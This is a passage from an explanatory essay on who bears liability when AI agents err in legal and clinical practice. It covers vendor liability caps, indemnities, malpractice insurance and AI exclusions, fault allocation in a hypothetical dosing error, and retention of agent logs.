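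Lawyers and clinicians usually can't limit their liability to clients and patients the way vendors limit theirs. Model Rule 1.8 forbids a lawyer to limit malpractice liability in advance unless the client has an independent lawyer for that agreement. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a form in which a hospital patient gave up the right to sue for negligence. A law firm that accepts a vendor's cap but can't impose one on its clients has to pay any damages it owes them above that cap.

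An indemnity protects a firm or clinic only if the vendor can pay. If a jury sets a patient's damages at $600,000 and assigns half the fault to an insolvent vendor, some states would leave the patient $300,000 short, while others would make the clinic pay the vendor's share. Before signing, a firm or clinic should ask for proof of the vendor's insurance and negotiate a higher cap on the vendor's liability for injuries and data breaches.

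### What malpractice insurance covers

Malpractice insurance typically covers claims that arise from professional services, and many physicians carry $1 million of coverage per claim. The refill easily qualifies as a professional service because a physician approved it. If the agent had sent the prescription by itself, the insurer might argue that no insured professional had provided the service. A clinic should get the insurer's written answer on coverage before it removes the approval step.

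Some insurers now ask about AI on their application forms, for example whether a law firm has a written AI policy and checks the output. An inaccurate answer can be worse for the applicant than an unfavourable one. If a clinic states that physicians review every refill but its log shows that some were not reviewed, the insurer may try to cancel the policy and refuse the claim.

AI exclusions have appeared first in business insurance other than malpractice cover. Verisk, whose standard forms many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for any use of AI, intended for policies that include some professional liability cover. Neither example shows what a particular malpractice policy contains, so lawyers and clinicians would need to read their own policies to find out.

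Most lawyers' policies, and many physicians', cover claims made during the policy year, even if the mistake happened earlier. An AI exclusion added at renewal could therefore leave a firm without cover for something its agent did the year before. Lawyers' policies also commonly exclude court sanctions, so a lawyer may personally have to pay a fine for false citations even if the insurer pays the client.

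### Should vendors pay more?

The main argument for moving liability to vendors is that they can prevent more mistakes. If an agent copies old doses at 500 clinics, the vendor can fix the fault with one update. The clinics would have to rely on thousands of tired physicians to catch the errors, and physicians in the message experiment missed most of the errors they were shown. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes proposals to make developers pay under product liability law, or to take away profits they made unjustly at others' expense, to give them a financial reason to design safer products. Kolt (2026) doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives and monitoring, will work on software that acts very fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret. If Kolt is right, penalising supervisors will prevent fewer mistakes by AI agents than by human staff.

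Professionals, on the other hand, know the client or patient and decide what the agent may do. The vendor may not know that a clinic has switched off a dose warning. A physician who faced no liability would have less reason to read the queue. Vendors would also pass on the cost, which might make useful tools too expensive for small practices. Chang replies that staffing agencies and recruiters have faced agency liability for decades without collapsing. But a serious medical injury can cost millions, so their experience doesn't show that a small health software company could afford the insurance.

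A sensible division of the $600,000 would follow the cause of the mistake. If the agent reads the wrong field at every clinic, the vendor should pay most of it. If the clinic switched off the dose warning, the clinic should pay most of it. If the physician saw a warning and clicked past it, the physician is mainly to blame, though the clinic still has to pay as the employer. American courts can already divide fault roughly like this, but contracts with low liability caps and broad indemnities can undo the division.

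The patient also has to find out which of these things happened, and the evidence is in records held by the people she is suing. If the vendor deletes its logs after 30 days and she hires a lawyer after 60, she may be able to prove only that a physician approved the wrong dose. A clinic that thinks the software was at fault has the same problem when it tries to recover its money from the vendor. Its contract should therefore require the vendor to keep the logs at least until the deadline for malpractice claims passes.
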